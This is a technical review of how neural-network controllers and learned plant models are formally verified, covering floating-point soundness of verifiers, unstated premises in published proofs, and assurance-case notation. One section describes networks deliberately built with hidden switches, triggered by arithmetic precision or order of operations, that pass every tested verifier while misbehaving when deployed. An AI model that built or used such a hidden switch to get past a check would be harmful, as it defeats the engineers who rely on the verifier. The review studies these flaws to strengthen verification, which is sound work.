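Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-valued network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce in its environment $\mathcal{E}$, which includes the hardware, the software, the number format and the order of operations. If the order can vary, one input $x$ has a set of possible outputs $r(x; \mathcal{E})$. When safety means that outputs are at least zero, the verifier must prove

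$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}):\quad z \ge 0,$$

where $D$ contains the inputs in question that the machine can represent.

Their proofs use the simplest possible network, a sum of constants. Take

$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$$

in single precision. From left to right, every intermediate result fits exactly, and interval arithmetic returns the interval from 2 to 2. This is theoretically sound, since the true sum is 2. But a machine that starts with $2^{24}$ loses each 1 as it adds it and gets 0, which is outside the interval.

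They derive the following results for interval arithmetic:

- Along any order of operations, the interval contains the exact sum.
- If the verifier follows the order that gives the machine's smallest result, the lower bound is low enough for every other order too. The same is true of the largest result and the upper bound.
- If the machine may use any order, there are sums for which a verifier that follows an unsuitable order misses a possible result.
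- Sorting the numbers by size or by absolute value does not always produce the smallest result.

On a machine with one fixed order, the verifier therefore only needs to follow that order with the machine's precision and rounding rules. If the order varies, the verifier needs the extreme orders. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding them is computationally intractable in general. More refined methods such as CROWN track how quantities depend on each other, but a sum of constants has no dependencies to use, so these methods reduce to interval arithmetic, or to a slightly wider version of it, and have the same weakness.

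### Networks built to react to their environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a few neurons to a handwritten-digit classifier. These neurons compute a sum whose result depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order in which the terms are added, and that result determines whether the network behaves normally or wrongly.

One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision but only 0.11 per cent in single precision. A second was accurate in single precision but not in double. Three more were sensitive to the order of operations, so changing the number of images processed together could be enough to change their accuracy. In the Julia library Flux on an ordinary processor, one of these three classified 98.11 per cent correctly when it received images one at a time and 0.11 per cent when it received them in tens. On a graphics processor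 it was the other way round.

They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 images. Every configuration detected the easiest of the order-dependent networks, and four detected the next. All ten missed the hardest order-dependent network and the network that reacted to precision, so none of the verifiers was practically sound.

The evidence for the hardest network is less direct, because the network worked normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, since it is very hard to establish which orders of operations a complex environment can use. They did observe the failure caused by precision, so that result does not depend on this argument. That failure is also easier to prevent, by running the verifier at the same precision as the machine that runs the network. They propose no practically sound verifier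 and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment.

### How the controller and the surrogate differ

Both networks pass through the verifier, but usually only the controller runs on the machine.

| | Controller | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rounding in the verifier | can invalidate the proof | can invalidate the proof |
| Bug in the verifier | can invalidate the proof | can invalidate the proof |
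| Different arithmetic on the machine | adds the error $c$ to the command | does not arise |
| Different arithmetic when engineers measured the error | no effect on the proof | must be added to the model error $m$ |

A hidden switch in a surrogate would therefore not make a robot misbehave directly. Planners such as Shen and Chou's run the surrogate on the robot's computer, but as part of the reachability calculation, so its rounding there counts as part of the verifier's arithmetic. But a perception network or a learned observer runs in the control loop, so it needs the same treatment as the controller.

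The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer has a surrogate that predicts a cart's distance from a wall, and measures its model error using a 16-bit copy to save time. Between 4 and 8 metres, 16-bit floating-point numbers are 3.9 millimetres apart, so rounding the prediction alone can shift it by almost 2 millimetres, as much as the model error in the earlier cart example. If the engineer then verifies the original network, the measured bound applies to the copy, and $m$ must also include the difference between the two networks' predictions. Measuring with the verified network in double precision avoids this problem.

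### How large is ordinary rounding?

The built networks show that there is no general guarantee. They do not show that rounding is a serious source of error in a normally trained controller. A standard result helps to estimate it. If a neuron adds $n$ products of weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, the rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ in single precision.}$$

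This is valid for every order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format.

In a three-layer controller where each neuron has 100 inputs between $-1$ and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 10, the rounding error in the first layer is at most 0.00006. Each later layer can magnify an incoming error tenfold and add up to 0.00006 of its own, so the output is wrong by at most about 0.007. If the output is a speed in metres per second, that error is about one seventh of the 0.05 m/s actuation error assumed for the cart that holds its position at a mark. Over 20 steps with the growth factor 0.95, it adds 9 millimetres to the bound on the gap between the cart and the surrogate. In double precision, it would add less than a nanometre.

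Actual rounding errors are usually far smaller than this worst case because they partly cancel, so sensor errors of centimetres will normally matter much more. But 9 millimetres is almost a quarter of the 4 centimetres the cart had to spare, so an engineer should calculate the figure before leaving it out. Averages of measured differences are not enough for a proof. *TAO*, which decides whether to accept a computed result, combines bounds derived from the floating-point standard with tighter limits from measured errors. Only the derived bounds cover errors larger than any yet measured.

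The comparison with sensor error is justified only if the sum in the formula is moderate for every neuron. In the small sum with $2^{24}$, the absolute values add up to about $2^{25}$, and the formula gives an error of up to 8. The possible results range from $-6$ to 10, which includes the 0 that interval arithmetic missed. A verifier that widened every neuron's range in this way would cover all orders of addition, but the ranges would often be loose. This does not contradict the results of Szász and colleagues, which concern verifiers that evaluate one order. An engineer who receives a network from a supplier should at least calculate these sums, because the supplier could have hidden a switch in the network.

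The formula also assumes that the machine adds up the products directly. Some libraries instead use faster methods for convolutions, which are common in image networks. One of the five implementations that Jia and Rinard attacked uses such a method and has larger rounding errors than the others.

Some controllers can turn a tiny rounding error into a large change in the command. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system that Clavière and colleagues verified, calculates five scores and gives the advice with the lowest score. If two scores are almost equal, rounding can make the deployed system give a different turn from the one in the proof. The bound $c$ on the command is then as large as the difference between the two turns. A verifier can handle this by following both pieces of advice whenever rounding could change which score is lower. Learned observers such as those of Berin-Costain and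 colleagues can also magnify rounding errors.

Conversion mistakes are probably a greater danger in practice than rounding. The file on the machine may contain weights from an earlier training run, or the program may feed the network metres instead of centimetres. Such errors are usually large enough to show up if the engineer runs a few thousand recorded inputs through both the deployed and verified networks, but that test may miss a rare rounding effect.

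### Checking the proof with a second program

Instead of trusting a large verifier, one can require it to produce a proof that a small program can check. For example, take the cart that starts 4 to 5 metres from a wall and must stay at least 2.2 metres away. After one second, its distance $x_1$ is at least 3.15 metres, and the next distance satisfies $x_2 \ge 0.8\,x_1 - 0.05$. The verifier reports the multiplier 0.8, and the checker calculates

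$$x_2 \;\ge\; 0.8 \times 3.15 - 0.05 \;=\; 2.47 \;>\; 2.2.$$

A proof checker can check the verifier's multiplier with exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multiplier or whether it rounded on the way, because a wrong multiplier would not give a valid conclusion.

For a real network, the verifier typically divides the problem into many cases, for example by whether a neuron is active or inactive, and supplies multipliers for each. The checker must confirm every case and check that the cases cover all possibilities. The proof can become very long, but each part needs only simple arithmetic. A flowpipe tool could use the same approach, since checking that one error interval fits inside another takes less work than finding a good interval.

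Proof checking protects against unsafe rounding and bugs in the verifier. The checker can have bugs too, but it is a much shorter program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a certifier that researchers have formally verified, and a method that uses an optimisation solver and is sound for floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, so at present a tool can win without producing any. A checked proof about the real-valued network does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

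### Integers instead of floating-point numbers

Fixed-point numbers, which are integers that count a fixed unit such as a thousandth, can make the deployed arithmetic easier to verify. Adding them is exact as long as the results fit in the available bits, so the order of addition does not matter. Rounding occurs only when the program scales a result back to the chosen unit, and the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard recommend networks with such reduced number formats.

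The proof must then also show that no intermediate result is too large. A 16-bit integer in thousandths can represent values only up to 32.767. Suppose the processor replaces larger values with this maximum and calculates 30 + 10 − 20. Working from left to right gives 12.767, but subtracting first gives the correct 20, so the result again depends on the order. A verifier can rule this out by bounding every partial sum, or the programmer can use wider integers for the sums.

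Converting the weights also introduces error. If a neuron has 100 inputs between $-1$ and 1, rounding each weight to the nearest thousandth can change its output by 0.05, far more than single-precision rounding would in the earlier example. The engineer should therefore verify the network with the converted weights, because a proof about the original network would need a much larger allowance $c$.

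### Verifying the program that runs the controller

The most direct approach is to verify the code the machine executes, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes in its title. The code specifies the number format and the order of each sum, so the analysis can follow the machine's rounding. The analysis can also find mistakes that don't appear in the network's mathematical description, such as a loop that skips the last weight.

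Precise analysis of floating-point code is slow. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet applied general methods for such analysis to network inference, which involves millions of operations. Controllers are often much smaller than image classifiers. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so such analysis may be practical for controllers of this size before it is for large vision networks.

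The code must also run as written. A compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, may reorder additions if its settings permit, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding. The engineer can forbid such changes, which usually makes the code slower, or analyse the machine instructions. On a small processor that performs one operation at a time, either approach gives the fixed order that a practically sound proof needs. If the network runs on a graphics processor with a closed-source library, the engineer may be unable to establish the order, and then has to rely on a bound that holds for every order.

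## Which premises do published proofs leave unstated?

An engineer who wants to apply a published proof to a machine has to find out which of the nine premises the paper states and which it leaves unstated. Li and colleagues collected the assumptions in 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 cover verification, 36 control and 25 runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates).

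They used grounded theory, a method from social research in which the categories emerge from the material:

1. They searched each paper for passages that state a guarantee, a condition for it, or what happens if the condition fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume", and left out statements that nothing could falsify. This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.
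2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, which they had revised on a pilot batch until every passage in it fitted.
3. They grouped the tags into four categories.

A time limit on a perception system, for example, counts under both timing and perception, so the 423 assumptions received 637 tags in total.

| Category | Share of tags | Tags in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | abstraction 35.5%, model validity 14.3%, two tags for neural networks 4.0% together |
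| External constraints | 19.0% | utility components 10.0%, environment and other agents 7.1%, human behaviour and faults 1.9% together |
| Physical | 18.7% | starting and operating states 6.0%; physical dynamics, actuation and timing 12.7% together |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensing and perception |

The figures marked "together" follow by subtraction. Timing, sensing, perception and actuation each account for less than 6 per cent.

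The abstraction tag covers properties of the model's mathematical form, such as linear equations. The model validity tag covers the premise about model error, which is how well the model matches the plant over a stated domain. By this tagging, papers make assumptions about the form of their model about two and a half times as often as about its accuracy. Some assumptions about accuracy may be tagged "utility components" instead, because that tag includes simulators.

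### What the counts can show

The average paper states about four assumptions, but a physical claim based on a closed-loop proof needs nine premises. The comparison is rough because one stated assumption can cover several premises, and not every paper needs all nine. For example, a stability theorem proved by hand needs no premise about a verifier's arithmetic.

The tag counts also give a minimum number of papers with no recorded assumption of a given kind. Sensing and perception together received 54 tags, so at least 50 of the 104 papers have no recorded assumption about either. Timing and actuation each received less than 6 per cent of all tags, which is at most 38, so at least 66 papers have no recorded assumption about timing and at least 66 have none about actuation. These minimums suppose that each tag came from a different paper, and the true numbers are higher if some papers have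 several such assumptions.

Li and colleagues found that perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of feasibility or performance, though one would expect it to matter most for safety. They mention a paper by Yang and Ozay (2021) as an exception. Its safety proof holds only if the number of missing measurements in any window of a given length stays below a stated limit.

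Assumptions specific to neural networks are rare too. Most papers with a learned component treat it as an ordinary function with convenient properties such as smoothness. The few explicit assumptions mostly concern properties fixed in training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant.

These figures cover only what the papers state, which may differ from what is true of deployed systems. A manufacturer may have tested its sensors thoroughly without publishing the results, and a stated assumption may be false. The tags also don't distinguish realistic assumptions from idealised ones. A paper that assumes sensor error of at most 2 centimetres and one that explicitly assumes perfect sensors would presumably each add one sensing tag.

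The coding was manual, and two people independently coded 10 to 20 per cent of the material, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Li and colleagues warn that the broad abstraction tag, which has about 226 entries, may include assumptions that belong under narrower tags. If a tenth of those entries were about sensing or perception, the share of those two categories combined would rise from 8.5 to about 12 per cent, which is still small.

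The selection of papers also affects the results. The survey left out research on real-time scheduling, where one would expect many assumptions about timing. Its search terms favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents modelling and verification.

The coders had no tag for the verifier's numerical soundness, which suggests that papers rarely mention it. They revised the tags until the tags fitted the pilot material, so a common assumption about rounding would probably have got its own tag. The coders also recorded what kind of language each assumption needs, and one kind, "algorithm", includes verifiers' search procedures. Some assumptions therefore refer to the verifier, but referring to its procedure doesn't establish that its rounding is safe.

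### Three papers with surrogates

The survey covers cyber-physical systems in general, so it may include few papers with a learned plant model. The next table therefore applies the nine premises to three papers that use surrogates and handle model error differently. "Bounded" means that the mathematical result includes a limit on the error, and "tested" means that an experiment varied it. For Mathiesen and colleagues, "not mentioned" refers to the main text.

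| Premise | Shen and Chou | Mathiesen and colleagues | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | bounded | does not arise | bounded, with a distribution |
| Environment and disturbances | stated; tested in simulation | stated; can be bounded | bounded, given a shift radius |
| Sensing | bounded at the start only | does not arise | stated without a separate bound |
| Deployed controller | not mentioned | does not arise | not mentioned |
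| Actuation | tested in simulation | does not arise | not mentioned |
| Model error | stated without a bound | bounded relative to equations | bounded with a probability |
| Behaviour between samples | bounded in continuous mode only | bounded in continuous time only | not mentioned |
| Verifier arithmetic | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Hazard | not mentioned | does not arise | does not arise |

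Mathiesen and colleagues bound the difference between a network and a set of equations. Their result involves neither a controller nor an unsafe region, so five premises do not apply to it. Anyone who uses the bound in a closed-loop proof has to supply those premises. Hashemi and colleagues compute reachable sets but do not compare them with an unsafe region in their experiments.

The only premise that all three papers rely on and none states is that the verifier's arithmetic is reliable. Mathiesen and colleagues use Marabou, a verifier based on a method for solving linear programs, and call the choice of tool "secondary". Mathematically this is right, since any sound verifier would do. But Szász and colleagues found that numerical errors caused some optimisation-based verifiers to give wrong answers, so the choice of tool can affect whether the result is true.

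Shen and Chou's paper leaves the sensing premise unstated. In the problem statement, the controller receives the state estimate $\hat{x}$, but in the section that computes the closed-loop reachable sets, it receives the state itself, $x(i\delta)$. From then on, the analysis assumes perfect sensing at every sampling instant.

For the cart that holds its position at a mark, the sensor error is 2 centimetres and the growth factor is 0.95. A starting box with a radius of 2 centimetres then contributes 0.7 centimetres to the bound after 20 steps. Sensor errors during the run add another 1.3 centimetres, which the starting box does not cover.

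Hashemi and colleagues add random noise to their simulated systems, which they say represents uncertainty in observation, dynamics or modelling. In the quadcopter test, however, the noise enters the equations of motion directly. A real sensor error would affect the motion only through the controller's command, so the size of its effect would depend on the controller. For the cart with $u = -0.5z$, a sensor error of 2 centimetres moves the cart by 1 millimetre per step. With $u = -25z$, it moves the cart by 5 centimetres. Adding 2 centimetres of noise to the position would therefore be far too much for the first controller and too little for the second.

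Probabilistic proofs also assume a distribution over starting states, in practice either uniform or truncated normal, whereas a worst-case proof needs only the set of possible starting states.

### A test that could have measured more

Shen and Chou give no bound on the model error, but their experiments produced data about it. They sampled 64 states from each of 1,000 random starting sets, ran them through what they call the true dynamics, and compared the volume of the resulting region with that of the certified set. These dynamics must be a simulator or a set of equations, because Shen and Chou describe their hardware test as qualitative.

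Volume measures how tight a set is, but two boxes can have the same volume without overlapping. Counting how many of the sampled runs stayed inside the surrogate's certified sets would test the model error. Shen and Chou instead report volumes and show pictures in which the runs and the sets closely overlap, which they take as evidence of the certificates' fidelity. A count would have taken almost no extra work. It would still have compared the surrogate only with the simulated dynamics, but a single run clearly outside a set would have shown that the certificate does not hold even for those dynamics.

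The simulations also included perturbations to the low-level control layer, of up to 0.015 in the pushing task and 0.1 for the quadrotor, so the table lists actuation as tested.

### What a missing premise can cost

Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out an important premise. They computed error bounds from one simulator and applied them to a second, noisier one that represented the real system, once with an allowance for the shift between simulators and once without.

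| System with stronger noise | Promised coverage | Runs within the error bound, shift included | Runs within the error bound, shift ignored | Runs inside the reachable sets, shift ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance 1.8 times as large | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% | 100% |
| Quadcopter, noise variance 2.2 times as large | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% | 56.5% |

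Without the allowance, the error bound fell short of the promised coverage in all three cases. For the oscillator, the reachable sets also fell short, containing 56.5 per cent of runs instead of the promised 77.

In the quadcopter tests, the error bound was too small for half of the runs in the second case, yet all 10,000 test runs stayed inside the reachable sets. The sets were loose enough to contain the runs even though the premise was false. With a tighter verifier, the same false premise could cause failures. Test runs that stay inside the computed sets are therefore good evidence about those particular sets but weak evidence about the premises used to compute them.

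These experiments are also an easier test than a real deployment. The second simulator had the same equations, controller and starting distribution as the first, and differed only in the strength of the noise. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories to check that the shift stayed within the allowed radius. Each quadcopter trajectory lasts 5 seconds, so collecting that many from a real aircraft would take about 17 days of uninterrupted flight. An engineer with that many real runs could calibrate the error bound without the simulator. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the shift is usually unknown in advance, but say it can be estimated from data.

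### Why do premises go unstated?

Benchmarks are probably the main reason published proofs leave premises unstated. Two verifiers can be compared fairly only on the same problem, so a published benchmark fixes the plant's equations, the controller and the starting set. Mathiesen and colleagues take most of their systems from an earlier paper so that they can compare their method with dReal. Hashemi and colleagues take their quadcopter's equations and its neural controller from a paper on another verification tool. In such benchmarks the equations define the plant, so there is no separate machine for the model to differ from. The benchmark usually supplies the exact state too. Akinwande and colleagues observe that most of the verification literature assumes a sensor that returns it.

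Benchmarks can contain premises that no physical machine could satisfy. In the quadcopter problem, the positions and velocities start anywhere between $-0.2$ and 0.2, but the three attitude angles and the three angular velocities start at exactly zero. A real quadcopter is always slightly tilted, so it would never start inside this set.

The experiments measure the shift radius in total variation. The roll angle starts at exactly zero with probability 1 in the simulator and practically 0 on a real aircraft, so the total variation between the two is practically 1, its largest possible value. The paper's theorem then gives no guarantee for the real aircraft, however accurate the simulator is in other respects. This is simple to fix by giving each angle a small range and repeating the analysis, but someone has to notice the problem first, and it causes no errors within the benchmark.

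Page limits are another possible reason, which Li and colleagues mention among the limitations of their survey. Page limits better explain why a paper leaves out a bound than why it leaves a premise unstated. Bounding an actuator's error requires building a test rig, running experiments and describing them, which could easily fill a paper, while stating the premise takes a sentence. Shen and Chou restrict their guarantees to the learned dynamics in eight words, and Clavière and colleagues use about as many to admit that an aircraft does not respond instantly to a new command.

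Premises may also go unstated partly because the work is divided between research fields. A verification researcher may leave the accuracy of the equations to the control engineer, who may in turn treat the verifier as a finished tool and leave its rounding to someone else. Timing belongs to a third group, the real-time systems researchers. The survey follows this division too, since it excludes real-time scheduling for practical reasons. But there is little direct evidence for this explanation. Li and colleagues recorded each paper's field, but they do not report whether verification papers leave out different assumptions from control papers.

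Notation also makes some premises easy to overlook. If a paper writes $u = h(x)$ for the controller and $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ for the plant, the repeated $x$ implies that the controller receives the true state, and the repeated $u$ implies that the actuators carry out the command exactly. A writer can make these assumptions without deciding to, and a survey that searches for phrases such as "provided that" is unlikely to find them.

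### Does a methods paper have to mention them?

A researcher who develops a faster verifier can reasonably reply that the paper is about a computation and makes no claim about any machine. Whether the computation is correct doesn't depend on what happens on a factory floor. DiffReach would be about 100 times faster than the older method in its benchmark even if no robot ever used it. If every such paper had to include sensor tests and actuator measurements, few people would have the resources to work on verifiers, and engineers would have worse tools.

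This reply is convincing if the paper's sentences are about the computation. One way to check is to ask what could prove a sentence false. "The computed sets contain every state that the surrogate can reach" is false only if there is a mistake in the mathematics or the program. "The planner keeps the block out of the forbidden region" is false if the block enters the region, so it is a physical claim, and the paper should state the premises it depends on.

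Papers use the word "certified" for different kinds of claim. Mathiesen and colleagues call a network certified if they have proved that it stays close to given equations. Shen and Chou have "certified neural dynamics" in their title, but their certificate covers the states that the network can reach, not its closeness to anything. An engineer who knows the first usage could easily read the second title as a promise of accuracy. The word "guarantee" is also ambiguous. Even Li and colleagues, who carefully separate the two kinds of guarantee, use the word inconsistently. They define it in their introduction as a property of the deployed system, but after separating the two kinds, they use it without qualification for the property of the model.

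The word "safe" is harder to restrict to a model, because people normally use it for things that can cause harm. A title can still make the restriction clear, as *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* does by naming the models its safety result applies to.

The context of a sentence can affect what it appears to claim, too. The first figure in Shen and Chou's paper shows a run on the real robot arm between two simulated runs. The caption says that the planner achieves the task with "tight, step-wise formal reachability guarantees under uncertainty". This is a fair description of the simulated runs if the reader remembers which model the guarantees cover. Next to a photograph of the robot, it reads as a claim about the real block on the table, and the paper only restricts the guarantees to the learned dynamics several pages later.

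Hashemi and colleagues go further and make a physical claim. In their abstract, they promise a set that contains the states reached "during deployment" with at least a chosen probability. They also say that their method uses additional sampled trajectories to quantify the shift between the surrogate and the deployed system, but these trajectories come from the simulator and contain no information about the deployed system. The paper's conclusion more accurately describes the guarantees as "assuming knowledge of an upper bound for distribution shift".

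## How should an assurance case record the premises?

An engineer who puts a machine into service has to supply the premises that a paper can leave out, and usually someone else has to check them. The usual document for this is an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines it, following the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with a systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration changed its approval process so that manufacturers could use assurance cases for insulin pumps, and that the Federal Aviation Administration accepts them for aviation systems.

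An assurance case can be ordinary prose, but in a long text it is hard to see which claims depend on which tests. Many authors therefore draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the notation, and version 3 of its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six basic elements. The examples below come from the cart that holds its position in front of a wall.

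| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (GSN calls it a goal) | rectangle | a statement that is true or false | The cart does not touch the wall within two seconds |
| Strategy | parallelogram | how lower claims support a higher one | Widen the surrogate's reachable set by the sum of the errors |
| Evidence (GSN: solution) | circle | a reference to a result | Motion-capture report of 12 May |
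| Context | rounded rectangle | a definition or a limit on scope | "The cart" means the version with the short bumper |
| Assumption | oval marked A | a statement without support | Nobody pushes the cart |
| Justification | oval marked J | the reason for a choice | Why two seconds is long enough |

Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. If two claims support a third, the author is asserting that together they are sufficient for it. SCSC points out that the notation only documents an argument, and that readers still have to judge it.

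### Assumption or claim?

A premise such as "each reading lies within 2 centimetres of the true position" can enter the case as an assumption or as a claim, with the same wording. In SCSC's translation of the notation into a common data format, an assumption is a claim with the status "assumed". The author must support a claim with evidence or further claims, but an assumption is "intentionally unsubstantiated", in the standard's words, and the notation has no arrow to connect it to supporting evidence.

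The notation uses a hollow diamond to mark an undeveloped claim, meaning one that still lacks support, so a reviewer can list everything that remains to be done. An assumption counts as complete with nothing beneath it, so unfinished work recorded as an assumption would be missing from that list. If the team has not tested the sensor yet, the sensing premise belongs in the case as an undeveloped claim.

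An assumption also applies to the entire argument below the element the author attaches it to, so nobody has to repeat it there. If a single oval near the top contains "The controller receives the true state", that assumption applies to the proof, the sum of the errors and the check at the start, even though it doesn't appear on those pages.

Most of the nine premises behind a physical claim should be recorded as claims. As a practical test, a premise should be a claim if it contains a number that affects the safety margin and that the team could measure or calculate. The premises about sensing, actuation, model error, movement between samples and the deployed controller's rounding all pass this test. For the cart, each additional centimetre of sensor error adds 6 millimetres to the bound on the gap between cart and surrogate, so taking the sensor bound on trust means taking the result on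 trust too. The team can also check the starting position with a start procedure, the wall's location with a survey and the verifier's arithmetic with a second program.

The premise about the environment should be split. "On a dry, level floor" can be context, which limits the scope of the claim. The case then doesn't cover wet floors, and somebody must show that the site is within the limit before anyone uses the cart. "Nobody pushes the cart" can be an explicit assumption, because the manufacturer can't test it but the owner of the site can put up a fence. Adelard, which makes software for writing assurance cases, says an explicit assumption can indicate uncertainty or mark a matter that another party will settle.

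An assurance case can reasonably keep some assumptions, because every chain of evidence stops somewhere. The motion-capture measurement relies on the calibration of its cameras, which relies on a reference length, and so on. An author who refuses to assume anything either never finishes or fills the gaps with weak evidence, which makes those claims look better supported than if they were recorded as assumptions.

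Assumptions can also connect the cases of different companies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases and an assumption links to the supplier's case that provides the missing information. A supplier of distance sensors might claim an error of at most 2 centimetres on non-reflective surfaces. Under SCSC's rules for modules, the supplier has to publish a claim together with its conditions, so the manufacturer would learn that the claim doesn't cover reflective surfaces. The record should name an owner for each assumption, because an assumption is much more dangerous if nobody is responsible for it.

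### What published patterns put in one box

A pattern is a reusable outline of an assurance case. In their pattern, Kaur and colleagues support a claim about the real system, G1, with two others. G2, the model guarantee, is that a model of the system, combined with the actual neural network, has the claimed property. G3, which covers the premises, is that the model is valid for the real system.

Their two patterns both develop G2. In the modular pattern, an engineer replaces the network with an abstraction with only one known property, such as a limit on its output. The engineer must then show that the closed loop is safe with any network that has this property, and that the actual network has it. In the holistic pattern, one tool analyses the model and the network together. Tools for analysing networks can also prove many things about a neural surrogate of the plant, but all of these results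 support G2, and G3 still needs evidence from the plant.

G3 therefore has to cover the sensors, the actuators, the equations of motion and the surroundings, and it is hard to name a measurement that would refute "the model is valid". Kaur and colleagues illustrate the holistic pattern with an F1/10 racing car in a hallway. When Ivanov and colleagues drove such cars, missing LiDAR reflections caused crashes. Such a crash leaves G2 true and makes G3 false, but G3's label does not show whether to look at the tyres, the motor or the walls. Kaur and colleagues' claim about the real car also covers only discrete instants, so a car that touched a wall between two of them would still satisfy it.

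A medical example comes closer to a surrogate, because the plant is a patient and a neural network predicts the patient's future blood glucose. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) considers an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. A control algorithm uses the network's prediction to choose the dose. The paper's template assumes that the predictions are safe and claims that the dosing is then safe. A separate claim about the predictions, in the same assurance case, supports this assumption.

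Bagheri and colleagues concentrate on the controller. They assume that the sensors and the pump have been adequately examined, and they leave the claim about integrating the network into the device undeveloped. They also mark with a P each piece of context that depends on whether the device serves one patient or a population. Robot builders could use a similar mark, since a model error measured on one cart may not apply to the next one built.

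One of their requirements is that the mean prediction error stay below a threshold. This is too weak for a safety argument. Suppose a network is wrong by 5 mg/dL in 99 predictions out of 100 and by 100 mg/dL in the remaining one. Its mean error is about 6 mg/dL, which may well be below the threshold. But if the bad prediction is 160 when the true level will be 60, the device may give insulin to a patient who is already below the safe limit of 70.

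Their other requirements include physical facts, such as that insulin lowers blood glucose, and they use formal verification to check such properties. A verifier could also have caught the fault in the cart's surrogate by showing that it made the same prediction for every command. Such a check confirms the direction of a response but not its size, so the case still needs a bound on model error.

In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a contract for each interface between a neural component and the rest of the system. The contract documents assumptions, such as sensor quality, environmental conditions and limits on delay, and the properties the component's output should have. They also want the interface to specify units, coordinate systems and how long an output is valid, which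 would prevent mistakes like feeding a network metres instead of centimetres. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status.

Their most useful proposal for a surrogate is to give contracts version numbers and update them along with the model, the training data and the operating domain. Their examples of assumptions don't include actuators or arithmetic, so a team that copied the examples would still miss several premises. Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models (large general-purpose networks such as language models) could draft contracts and look for missing assumptions, provided somebody checks the drafts independently.

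### Recording reasons for doubt

An author who wants approval has little incentive to write down what might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to correct this by having authors search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Authors have to record each defeater and then refute it, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt.

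Version 3 of GSN has a similar device. A dashed arrow runs from a counter-claim or a piece of counter-evidence to the element it challenges, and if the challenge succeeds, the author crosses out that element. A counter-claim without evidence only raises a doubt, which stays on the diagram until somebody settles it. Others can dispute the challenge in turn.

The arrow from a challenge has to point to the part of the argument that is in doubt. SCSC warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when the mistake is in how the argument uses it. The crashes of the F1/10 car, for example, are evidence against the claim about the sensor, so the arrow should point there. If someone crossed out the proof instead, the verification team would recheck a correct computation and find nothing wrong.

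Similarly, if the engineers measured the cart's model error only in states the surrogate reaches, every measurement may be accurate. The challenge then belongs on the arrow between the measurements and the claim.

Challenges are also the only way to attach evidence to an assumption. To cite a report that the fence around the cart is in good order, the author has to turn the assumption into a claim. But if visitors have pushed the cart twice in the past month, a reviewer can enter the incident log as a challenge and cross out the assumption "nobody pushes the cart".

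### Should confidence be a number?

Someone who has to approve the cart may want to know how likely the top-level claim is to be true. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) answers such questions with a conservative Bayesian analysis, which starts from partial knowledge about the system, adds data from operation, and takes the most pessimistic prediction compatible with both. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a single measure can express confidence in an assurance case.

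Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the nine premises. The reviewer can then be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent sure that all nine are true, depending on how far the reasons for doubt overlap. Nobody has data on how the doubts are related, and a range this wide would support almost any decision. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the argument needs a tenth premise.

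Avoiding numbers altogether would also be a mistake, because "extensive testing" can mean 20 runs or 20,000. A reasonable compromise is to give a probability where a sampling procedure produced it and to argue the rest in words. In GSN, those words can go in a separate argument for trusting a step, marked by a small black square on the step's arrow. For the cart, the square belongs on the step from the premises to the physical claim, where the author should explain why the list of premises is complete, for instance by following the signal around the loop.

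### What aviation and machine-learning guidance asks for

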